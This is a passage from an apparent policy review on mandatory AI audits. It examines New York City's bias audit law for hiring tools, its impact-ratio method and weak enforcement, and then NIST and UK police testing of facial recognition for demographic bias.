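In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues call for requiring both the makers and the users of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards and to disclose the key findings. They also want companies to tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them. But their respondents ranked accreditation of auditors and a central oversight body among the lowest of 13 priorities. Most preferred separate regulators for separate industries, and the researchers acknowledge fears that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups. This complicates the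 case for acting early, because other supporters of a mandate rely on that kind of supervision to keep bad auditors out.

Manheim and colleagues start from a different problem, that an AI standard can be out of date soon after publication. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and generate images. They argue that fixed and inconsistent standards can do harm, and propose a permanent Audit Standards Board to keep revising the standards. If they are right, BSA's "comprehensive" standards may never be finished, and a body able to keep standards current would be a better sign of readiness. They add that audit standards do not necessarily imply regulation, so their proposal is compatible with voluntary audits.

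Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, argue that a mandate would create the first demand for audits. A public body modelled on the financial board would certify auditors, review their work and publish the results. As people learned which auditors to trust, more companies would want a trusted auditor's approval, producing what Farley and Lansang call a "virtuous cycle". They also suggest that a company that failed an audit could have a period to repair its system, during which the law would suspend liability for claims arising from it. Vendors would then have less reason to fear what an audit might find, but an applicant rejected by the system could be left without a remedy in the meantime.

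Auditors have also supported mandates, which would bring them customers. Brown (2022), chief executive of the audit firm BABL AI, welcomed New York City's hiring law in a letter to the city. The letter noted that the law didn't say whether a company's internal auditors counted as independent, whether a firm could sell both advice and audits to one client, or whether the auditor had to run the tests or could check tests that the company had run. Brown wanted the city to settle these questions in its rules. Seven months later BSA cited similar gaps as a reason not to require outside auditors, a position that also suited its business interests.

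Brown later gave an account less favorable to early mandates in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), which discusses the platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to Brown, an existing international standard, ISAE 3000, already covered how to conduct the audits, including the auditor's independence and evidence, and the big accounting firms could check whether a platform had followed its procedures. But criteria for judging how the platform's algorithms behaved were largely absent, so each firm had to construct its own from the law and its own judgement. Brown takes this gap as a guide to where the field should work next, though a platform that had to pay for the audit might see it as proof that the law came too soon.

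### Delays, narrow duties and registers

A legislature can take a middle course between an immediate general mandate and no mandate by delaying the audit requirement, narrowing it, or imposing duties on auditors first. Each option addresses a different part of the prematurity argument.

A law that requires audits from a later date is mainly an answer to missing standards. Unlike simply waiting the same number of years, it gives standards committees a deadline and audit firms a reason to train staff before the first customers arrive. Farley and Lansang cite the Clean Air Act of 1970, which set emission limits that would apply within five years even though nobody had the technology to meet them. They also cite a 2006 case in which a federal court upheld an order giving internet phone companies 120 days to connect emergency calls, despite one company's objection that this was not feasible.

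Neither precedent fits AI audits closely. Engineers could measure a car's exhaust, so everyone could tell whether a manufacturer had met the limit, but many AI audits lack an agreed measurement. Carmakers could also assign their own engineers to the problem, whereas an AI company must hire an auditor from an industry it does not control. In the phone case, the regulator had test evidence that the technology worked.

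A delayed start date also has to be believable. If audit firms expect the legislature to postpone it, they have little reason to hire, and there will be too few auditors when the date arrives. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing reports at least quarterly on how much auditing the field can supply and how good it is. A legislature could then base its timetable on those figures, although people would still have to agree on how to measure quality.

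A law can work around missing methods by requiring only audits that somebody knows how to do. Of the survey respondents, 53% wanted mandates only for high-stakes systems, and 42% wanted them for all AI systems. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest of their four levels of assurance and regard the top two as not yet feasible. They describe government purchasing as a possible middle ground. A health ministry, for example, could buy only from developers that had passed a specified audit.

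O'Neil feared that laws would fix the meaning of an audit and that "it'll be too narrow". A résumé tool, for example, could pass an audit of selection rates even if it were useless at identifying good employees. Faveri and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could instead require an assessment without prescribing its content, which would leave industry free to improve its methods. But a company could then meet the requirement with a cursory check. Among the survey respondents, 47% wanted the law to define audits explicitly and 53% preferred it to provide standards and guidelines.

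A register of auditors partly addresses the lack of an established profession. Buyers can see who offers audits, and an authority can remove auditors who misbehave. Senator John Hickenlooper wanted to go further and create a path to certification for third-party auditors, according to Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* (2024). But being on a register is weak evidence of competence unless applicants must meet a standard and someone later inspects their work. The register may also attract few names unless audits are mandatory. Even then, it would help both sides by replacing their rival guesses about the number of auditors with a count.

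### Whether demand would bring good auditors

A law can make companies pay for audits without making them want rigorous ones, so BSA's warning about shopping for lenient auditors would still apply. Auditors want repeat business from vendors, and the applicants who would benefit from a tougher audit are not the ones paying for it. O'Sullivan predicted that a loosely worded mandate would bring "a whole rush of disingenuous businesses".

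More demand may also fail to bring good auditors to the systems that most need them. Brundage and colleagues point out that audit firms are usually much smaller than AI developers and could face lawsuits out of proportion to their fees. Audit firms may therefore sensibly turn down the riskiest systems.

Supporters can reply that the voluntary market already has these faults. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired O'Neil's firm to audit it. The audit covered the documentation of one assessment and did not independently test HireVue's data or models. HireVue then required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the report. If companies will advertise audits anyway, the choice is partly about whether the client or the law sets the terms.

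Their main answer is public oversight of auditors, which has some support from other fields. Raji and colleagues cite research finding that inspections by the American accounting board improved audits by driving weaker firms out of the market. In another study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Food inspection was already an established field, so these findings also suggest that inconsistency among auditors is normal and that a working system can reduce it.

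An oversight body would itself need criteria for judging auditors, which seems to bring back the original problem. But it could start with rules that do not depend on settled AI criteria, such as banning conflicts of interest, requiring enough evidence for each conclusion, and punishing firms that hide the limits of their work. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Wide disagreement would show the public that the method was unreliable, though two auditors who agreed could both be wrong. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software for interpreting DNA evidence, describes audits that complied with the relevant standards but were still inadequate.

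It also matters who oversees the auditors. A trade association for AI auditors hopes eventually to investigate members who ignore its standards, according to IAPP's *A new association wants to professionalize the AI auditing industry*. Its backers include BABL AI and Eticas, which both sell bias audits, so the companies with the most to gain from more auditing would be supervising it. For this reason, Farley and Lansang want a government body to do this instead.

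But the defence of early mandates works only if the oversight exists. Farley and Lansang note that New York City's law did not provide for significant oversight of auditors, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing ecosystem that made hiring fairer. The argument for acting early gives little support to a legislature that can pass a mandate but cannot fund or agree on supervision. Brundage and colleagues, who want auditing to grow quickly, warn that demanding the impossible "encourages corner-cutting".

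### Where the two sides part

The two sides could agree on how many auditors and standards exist today and still disagree about a law requiring audits, because they make different predictions about what will happen next, which could be tested against evidence.

- Does a mandate attract competent auditors, or only more sellers? Counting firms will not settle this. It would help to know whether different firms reach similar conclusions about the same system, and whether they find serious faults.
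- Do standards arrive sooner when a law depends on them? If committees with a legal deadline work no faster than others, a delayed start loses much of its purpose.
- Does the field mature without a mandate? If customers, insurers and courts produce good audits by themselves, the circle is weaker than its proponents think.
- Can supervision keep auditors honest while clients still choose and pay them? If it cannot, a mandate would also have to change how auditors get their work.
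- Do legislators repair a poor first law? Early mistakes are cheap if they do. If the first method stays in force for years, BSA is right to worry about writing it into law.
- Does a weak audit leave people worse off than no audit? Supporters can tolerate a clumsy start if it merely wastes some money, but not if it persuades people to trust a harmful system.

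## Hiring: New York City's bias audit law

New York City's council passed the bias audit law, Local Law 144, in late 2021 despite the arguments for waiting. The law covers certain software used in hiring and promotion. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The council left the detailed rules and enforcement to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which received the objections from BSA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

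### How the law works

The law makes the employer or employment agency that uses the tool responsible for the audit. A retailer that uses a résumé-ranking tool, for example, must make sure that an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, even though the vendor built it and may hold most of the data. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) attribute this choice mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since most vendors are probably based elsewhere. A vendor may commission an audit for its own purposes, but the employer remains responsible.

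The retailer first has to work out whether the law covers its tool. The statute applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

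These tests can give odd results. Data & Society, a research institute, asked about one of them in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the city's collection of responses to its second draft. Suppose the software's score counts for 20% of a decision and eight other factors count for 10% each. The law covers the tool, because its score has the most weight. But if the score counts for 49% and an interview for 51%, the tool falls outside this test. Few employers assign such weights, so most can describe their process in whichever way is convenient.

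If the tool is covered, the retailer hires an auditor. The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *New York City set to enforce AI law*, explains that the auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and must not be employed by or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The rules do not require the auditor to have a licence, training or experience.

The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real candidates. Employers that use the same tool can pool their records, and an employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data", which the rules define only as data that are not historical.

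The auditor compares the rates at which a tool selects people from each group or, if the tool scores people, the share of each group that scores above the median. Each group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. With two sexes and the seven racial and ethnic categories that federal agencies use, a full audit has up to 23 ratios. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

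The law sets no passing score, so an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 can comply without changing the tool. But publishing a ratio below the usual 0.8 threshold can expose the employer to a claim under another law.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the rates, the ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must tell candidates ten days in advance that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for another process, but the employer need not provide one unless other laws require it. Fines start at $375 for a first violation and rise to $1,500 for the third and later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately.

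The law formally took effect on 1 January 2023, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. But the Department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) shows that it published a second draft of its rules nine days earlier and held a hearing on that draft on 23 January. It postponed enforcement to 15 April, adopted final rules that month, and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. This was hardly the delayed start that supporters of mandates recommend, because the Department spent most of the six months writing the rules and auditors had about three months to prepare after the rules were final.

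### What the ratio can hide

The example of 1,000 applicants used for BSA's objection about missing data can also show how far a published ratio might be from the true one. Among the 750 who disclosed their sex, the tool selected 100 of 400 men and 70 of 350 women, for a ratio of 0.80. The other 250 are again half men and half women, but suppose this time that the tool selected 50 of them. The true ratio depends on how many of those 50 were women.

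| The 50 selected applicants who did not disclose their sex | Rate for all 525 men | Rate for all 475 women | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 28.6% | 14.7% | 0.52, against women |
| 28 men and 22 women | 24.4% | 19.4% | 0.79, against women |
| 25 men and 25 women | 23.8% | 20.0% | 0.84, against women |
| All women | 19.0% | 25.3% | 0.75, against men |

The reported 0.80 therefore cannot rule out a serious bias against women, or even a bias against men. But the first and last rows apply only if everyone selected from the undisclosed group was of the same sex. If the tool treated these applicants much like the others, as in the second row, the ratio is almost the same as the published one. The published ratio is informative if people who withhold their sex resemble people who disclose it, but an auditor usually cannot check this.

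For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing, and in several the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues then calculated how far each published ratio could be wrong. Let *x* be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all of them belonged to one group, that group's selection rate would be lowest if the tool selected none of them, at selected ÷ (applied + *x*), and highest if it selected them all, at (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*). For the women in the example, these limits are 70/600 and 320/600. Dividing by the men's 25% gives an impact ratio between 0.47 and 2.13. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios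 could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

These limits are wider than those in the table because they don't account for how many of the undisclosed applicants the tool selected. The rules only require employers to publish the number of such applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recommend also publishing the selection rate for this group, which would narrow the range with almost no extra work.

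Using the median can also hide disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and they are 120 men and 80 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.67. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, warned the Department about this in January 2023 and suggested also reporting the ratio at the 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles, using the same data. It also pointed out that a tool and a human reviewer could each have a ratio of 0.81, just above the usual threshold, and together produce one of 0.66. The city kept the median and required testing of the tool alone.

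### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* finding five companies' published audit results with the help of tips from lawyers and auditors.

That autumn, Wright and colleagues ran a more systematic search. They trained 155 students to look for audit reports and candidate notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell University graduates, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the rates may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

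Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether these figures reflect widespread violations of the law, a problem they call "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might not know about the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it prefers to keep private. It might have sent its notice by email, or put the documents where nobody finds them. Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot work out what share of the covered employers that is.

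Wright and colleagues also sent the employers a survey, which only 26 completed. Of those, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also found employers avoiding the tools even without enforcement. The law may therefore have changed some hiring without producing an audit. This could help or harm applicants, depending on whether human reviewers are less biased than the software.

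Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, searched for over a year and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. They found 25 reports for 2023 but 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of them, although the law requires a new audit every year a tool is in use.

Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. A single violation of the city's law could cost at most $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case could cost much more, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client to keep an unfavourable audit private. Of 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from 13 distinct reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit.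 Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8.

The later collection looks less favorable to employers. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This is consistent with the earlier count, because one audit can contain many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be included in the 53%. All the low ratios appeared in comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

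### What the published audits contained

The audits varied greatly in quality. Auditors used historical data in three quarters of the reports and test data in 16%. In one case, the auditor appears to have generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would mean the scores contain no information about how the tool treats anybody. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

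Auditors even disagreed about how to calculate impact ratios. Under the city's formula, no ratio can exceed 1, because the highest rate is always the divisor. But 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, a very small group might have the highest rate, at 60%. If the auditor ignores that group when choosing the divisor and uses a larger group's 50%, the small group gets a ratio of 1.2 and every other group's ratio is higher than under the official formula.

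Pooling data from several employers made it hard to learn anything about a particular one. Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical figures in reports that different companies had posted about HireVue's tools, all from the same auditor, DCI Consulting Group. Pooled data could explain the matching figures without any wrongdoing, but a candidate reading one company's audit could not tell how many of the applicants in it had applied to that company.

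The 2% exemption excluded some of the people most exposed to unfair treatment. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios on this ground, mostly those for indigenous groups. In a pool of 50,000 applicants, a group that makes up 1.9% has 950 members, enough to detect a large gap, although ratios from small samples are unreliable. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) want the city to abolish the exemption. They also suspect that some audits used data from outside New York, which the rules do not forbid. Both work for the audit firm Eticas, which sells software for complying with the law.

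Some companies drew conclusions that their audits could not support. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were not influenced by "any biases", although the public version did not report the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

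### What the city did to enforce it

The Department relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants rarely know whether an employer used a covered tool, and it is hard to find out from the employer's website. Wright and colleagues' students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the Department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt summarise its methods in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI, which sells bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, tested the complaint system and repeated the Department's review of 32 companies that had published audits. They found at least 17 potential violations where the Department had found one problem. These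 concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

These are possible violations, not legal findings, and one company may account for several. The sample also excludes employers that published nothing. But both teams looked at the same companies, and the Department had the means to do better. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Department did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when it assessed possible violations. The summary also says that 75% of test calls to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the Department. In one call, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

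Researchers and the Comptroller disagree about how much the law itself was to blame for weak enforcement. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the Department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the Department could look for violations on its own initiative but rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, the city could have enforced the law more actively without amending it.

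The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Null compliance weakens the claim about evidence, since an agency that waits for complaints about tools that applicants cannot see will receive little evidence either way. The Department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to consult technical experts and monitor whether employers renewed their audits. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all of the Comptroller's 17 cases.

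The City Council ordered further study in *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a report on how algorithmic tools, including hiring tools, affect employees. State legislators have proposed bills that would close the gap in coverage and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*. In August, the employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still presented the Comptroller's findings as the important news about Local Law 144.

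### The January 2023 claims, tested

BSA was right that auditors had no consensus standard. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and experts between July and December 2023. The auditors among them said they relied on their own codes or borrowed from general assurance standards. They disagreed about whether an auditor could also advise the client, and some rejected the title of auditor. The city's formula specified the central calculation, but auditors still had to decide which records to use and how to treat gaps in them. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

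BSA was also right that no professional body governed AI auditors, since nobody could bar a bad one from practising. But its claim that no such body trained them was too strong. ForHumanity, a charity that drafts audit criteria, told the Department on the same day that it already ran certification schemes and educational programmes for auditors. Other bodies and credentials have appeared since.

The random scores and inconsistent ratios show that audit quality was uneven, as predicted. BSA expected quality to follow price, but this remains untested because the published reports do not include what clients paid.

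There is much less evidence that employers shopped for lenient auditors. Almost all the 2024 reports that Gerchick and colleagues could match with a 2023 report came from the same auditor as the earlier report. Employers might still have chosen a lenient firm at the start, but they could more easily avoid a bad result by deciding that the law did not cover their tool or by not publishing the audit.

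BSA and the U.S. Chamber were largely right about data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted handing over records and confidentiality agreements hindered them. Some clients had collected no data on sex or ethnicity. Auditors often guessed people's race or sex from their names, although the rules prohibit it, and one client assumed its applicants were half men and half women because the national population is. Still, most published audits used historical data, so auditors could often get at least some of what they needed.

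Auditors can lack data for two reasons, and only one of them supports BSA's preference for using employees as auditors. The first is that a vendor may not trust an outside auditor with its data. An auditor employed by the vendor would already have access, but the vendor might well trust a customer's staff no more than an outsider. The second is that when applicants decline to state their race, nobody has that information, so an employee of the vendor or the customer would face the same gap as an outside auditor.

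### Immature auditing or a narrow law?

Many people told the city in advance that its definition would exempt most tools. BABL AI wrote that employers very rarely used a tool in any of the three ways the draft described. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would describe every tool as one part of a "holistic inquiry". The first draft covered tools used to "overrule or modify" a human conclusion, but the second removed "or modify".

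Business groups had wanted a narrow definition. The U.S. Chamber asked the Department to cover a tool only if an employer relied on nothing else. The payroll company ADP had welcomed the first draft's definition because it excluded "supplemental" uses of machine learning. Groves and colleagues analysed 46 comments on the second draft and found that vendors sought narrower definitions and more exceptions. Interviewees who knew how the city drafted the law blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers, and *Auditing Work* concludes that this lobbying narrowed the law so much that most companies considered themselves exempt.

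The evidence for that conclusion is good but incomplete. It covers what industry asked for, what the Department did, and the opinions of people close to the process, but not the Department's internal reasoning. Some of the researchers had also submitted their own comments in favour of a broader law. Business groups also didn't get everything they wanted. The Department refused to limit the law to tools used alone, kept the ban on employees as auditors, and gave companies less time than ADP had requested.

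Whatever the reason for the narrow definition, better auditors could not have prevented the failure it produced, because an auditor cannot examine a tool that an employer has declared exempt. A professional body for auditors could not have made employers publish unfavourable results, and callers' complaints would not have reached the right office under any audit standard. The law's narrow scope, the discretion it left to employers and its weak enforcement best explain why so few audits became public and why the Department rarely acted on those that did.

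The immaturity of auditing better explains the faults in the audits themselves. Stronger professional rules could have stopped auditors from using random scores, choosing their own comparison groups or declaring that a tool had passed based on very little data. More enforcement alone would not have fixed all of this, because much of what Gerchick and colleagues criticise was legal. Those who called auditing immature had identified a real weakness, and the city did little to make up for it. It did not accredit auditors, collect their reports in one place or inspect a sample of their work.

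The use of the median is harder to classify. BSA had warned that a formula could not replace an agreed standard, and the city did write a crude measure into its rules. But Credo AI had offered a better measure before the rules were final, so a lack of methods does not explain the city's choice. The city could also improve a method when commenters pointed out a flaw, as it did between its first and second drafts, when it replaced an even cruder formula based on average scores.

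The law did not test whether there would be enough auditors. Gerchick and colleagues could name 11 auditors behind the 44 reports, which 31 organisations had posted. A few firms can easily serve a market of that size, especially when one pooled dataset can cover several employers. If the Department had kept the council's broader wording, thousands of employers might have needed an audit in the same year, and there could well have been a shortage of auditors.

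## Biometrics: facial recognition tests and European certification

Auditors under New York's hiring law had no agreed audit standard and often lacked data on applicants. People who test facial recognition have an easier task, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and governments hold millions of photographs of people whose identity they know. The American standards institute NIST has tested commercial face recognition since 2000, although no general audit law requires vendors to take part. Measurement matured early and largely without a mandate, but good laboratory tests have had limited influence on how police forces and shops use the software.

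### How NIST tests face recognition

Vendors send NIST a working copy of their software and pay nothing. NIST runs it on photographs it keeps sealed so that vendors can't train on them, and publishes the error rates under each vendor's name. Vendors don't have to reveal how their software works, which avoids much of the conflict over trade secrets that troubled New York's auditors. They also have a commercial reason to enter, since buyers can look up the results. New vendors were still joining in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

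Facial recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, and the system's owner chooses the threshold.

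Suppose a tester uses facial recognition software to compare a million pairs of photographs of different people from group A and a million from group B, with the same threshold. The software accepts 30 pairs from group A and 600 from group B as matches, so the false match rates are 0.003% and 0.06%. The tester then compares 10,000 pairs from each group in which both photographs show the same person. The software rejects 50 pairs from each group, so the false non-match rate is 0.5% in both. At a passport gate, this system would delay honest travellers from the two groups equally often, but an impostor from group B using the passport of someone else in that group would be 20 times as likely to get through as an impostor doing the same in group A.

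The two errors also have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false non-matches depend heavily on photo quality, so poor lighting on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height can produce a gap between groups. A better camera won't fix the gap in false match rates, which appears even when the photos are good, for example because the vendor trained the software on too few faces from one group.

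Small error rates add up when a system searches a database, because it compares each person with everyone on the list. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the scientist who presents NIST's tests, gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats. If the false match rate is one in a million, an honest visitor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering an alert. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino should expect five false alerts a day.

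The number of false matches also depends on the make-up of the database. In another of Grother's examples, a database holds 20,000 people from one group, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with a rate of 1 in 10 million. Searching for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom are in the database, should produce about 200 false matches for the first group and eight for the second. The error rates differ by a factor of 100, but the numbers of false matches differ by a factor of 25, because the second group has four times as many people in the database. A laboratory can measure the error rates, but only the system's user knows who is in the database and whom it searches for.

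### "Gender Shades" and Amazon's objections

The best-known audit of face software, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested how accurately commercial services guess a person's sex from a photograph, not how accurately they recognise faces. Academic researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped them by sex and skin tone. The services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, mislabelled at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

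Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months of its publication. Raji and Buolamwini think that naming them publicly prompted the improvement, and the poor results of Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, fit that explanation. But the comparison is small, and without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell whether they were improving too.

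Amazon disputed the result. Matt Wood, a manager in the company's cloud division, argued in early 2019 that guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising them, and that the researchers had used an outdated version of the software. He reported that a newer version made no false matches against a database of a million faces at the 99% confidence threshold Amazon recommended to police.

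Wood was right that the tasks differ. Software can mislabel a woman as a man and still correctly match two photographs of her, so the 31.4% doesn't measure how often Amazon's product would point police to the wrong person. But in December of that year, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported similar gaps in recognition itself. The study covered nearly 200 algorithms, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, but not Amazon's, which the company had not submitted. It found higher false match rates for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young. The rates often differed between ethnic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, but the gaps varied greatly between algorithms, and some of the most accurate algorithms had small ones.

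The complaint about the version concerns how long a result stays valid, not whether the method was sound. Any audit of software that changes every few months will go out of date, and NIST deals with this by continually testing new submissions. Amazon's point about thresholds was serious because a different threshold can greatly change the number of false matches. But a vendor's recommendation does not bind its customers, and British police forces later chose a less accurate setting because it gave them more suspects.

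### What NIST finds now

Face recognition has improved much since those disputes. Grother ran several algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 produced strong matches.

Some products still have much higher false match rates for some groups than for others. In the June 2026 talk, Grother presented results for an algorithm that the Slovak company Innovatrics had submitted in March 2023, with the threshold set to allow about three false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. These comparisons are hard because the two people share a sex, age group and country of birth, but they are the relevant ones if an impostor chooses a victim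 who looks similar. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that vendors can narrow a gap by changing their training data.

NIST summarises such gaps in several ways. With the earlier example's rates of 0.003% and 0.06%, the worst rate is 20 times the best, about 4.5 times the geometric mean of the two, and 1.9 times their ordinary average. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures. NIST still calls its summary measures a draft and sets no limit that an algorithm must meet.

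International standards have developed alongside the tests. ISO/IEC 19795-1, first published in 2006, sets out how to test biometric performance, and ISO/IEC 19795-10, added in 2024, covers how to measure differences between demographic groups. When BSA wrote in January 2023 that there was no consensus on AI auditing standards, testers of biometric software had been using an agreed measurement standard for years. BSA's broader point partly holds, because the standard covers how to measure errors but not how large a gap between groups is acceptable or how to audit an organisation that uses the software.

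### Police forces and shops

British police forces have had their face recognition software tested more openly than most other users have. One reason is that public authorities in Britain have a legal duty to consider how their actions affect equality, although this duty does not explicitly require audits. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by not doing enough to find out whether its live facial recognition was biased.

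Live facial recognition systems compare people walking past a camera with a watchlist. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), conducted for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police, tested the NeoFace software made by the Japanese company NEC. Mansfield works at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. At a threshold of 0.6, Computer Weekly reported, the system would wrongly flag one person in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 faces and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. At the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, the system produced more false alerts, and significantly more of them concerned Black people than Asian or white people.

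The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at Cambridge, welcomed the study and the improved accuracy but said more was needed to make police use fair and accountable. According to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*, the Metropolitan Police cited the study as showing no statistically significant bias, but others have disputed that reading. The result supports the police only if the system's match threshold stays at 0.6 or above.

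It also applies only to the software that NPL tested. Essex Police announced that it would set its own system to "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, but it used software from a different company, Corsight, whose scores have no fixed relation to those from the software NPL tested. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out the mistake. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has since evaluated Corsight's software. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live recognition, according to the parliamentary research service POST.

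The most troubling British results concern searches after a crime, in which police compare a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month through the Police National Database, using software from the German company Cognitec. The database gained face searching in 2013, but the Home Office commissioned independent testing only in the winter of 2023 and published the findings in December 2025.

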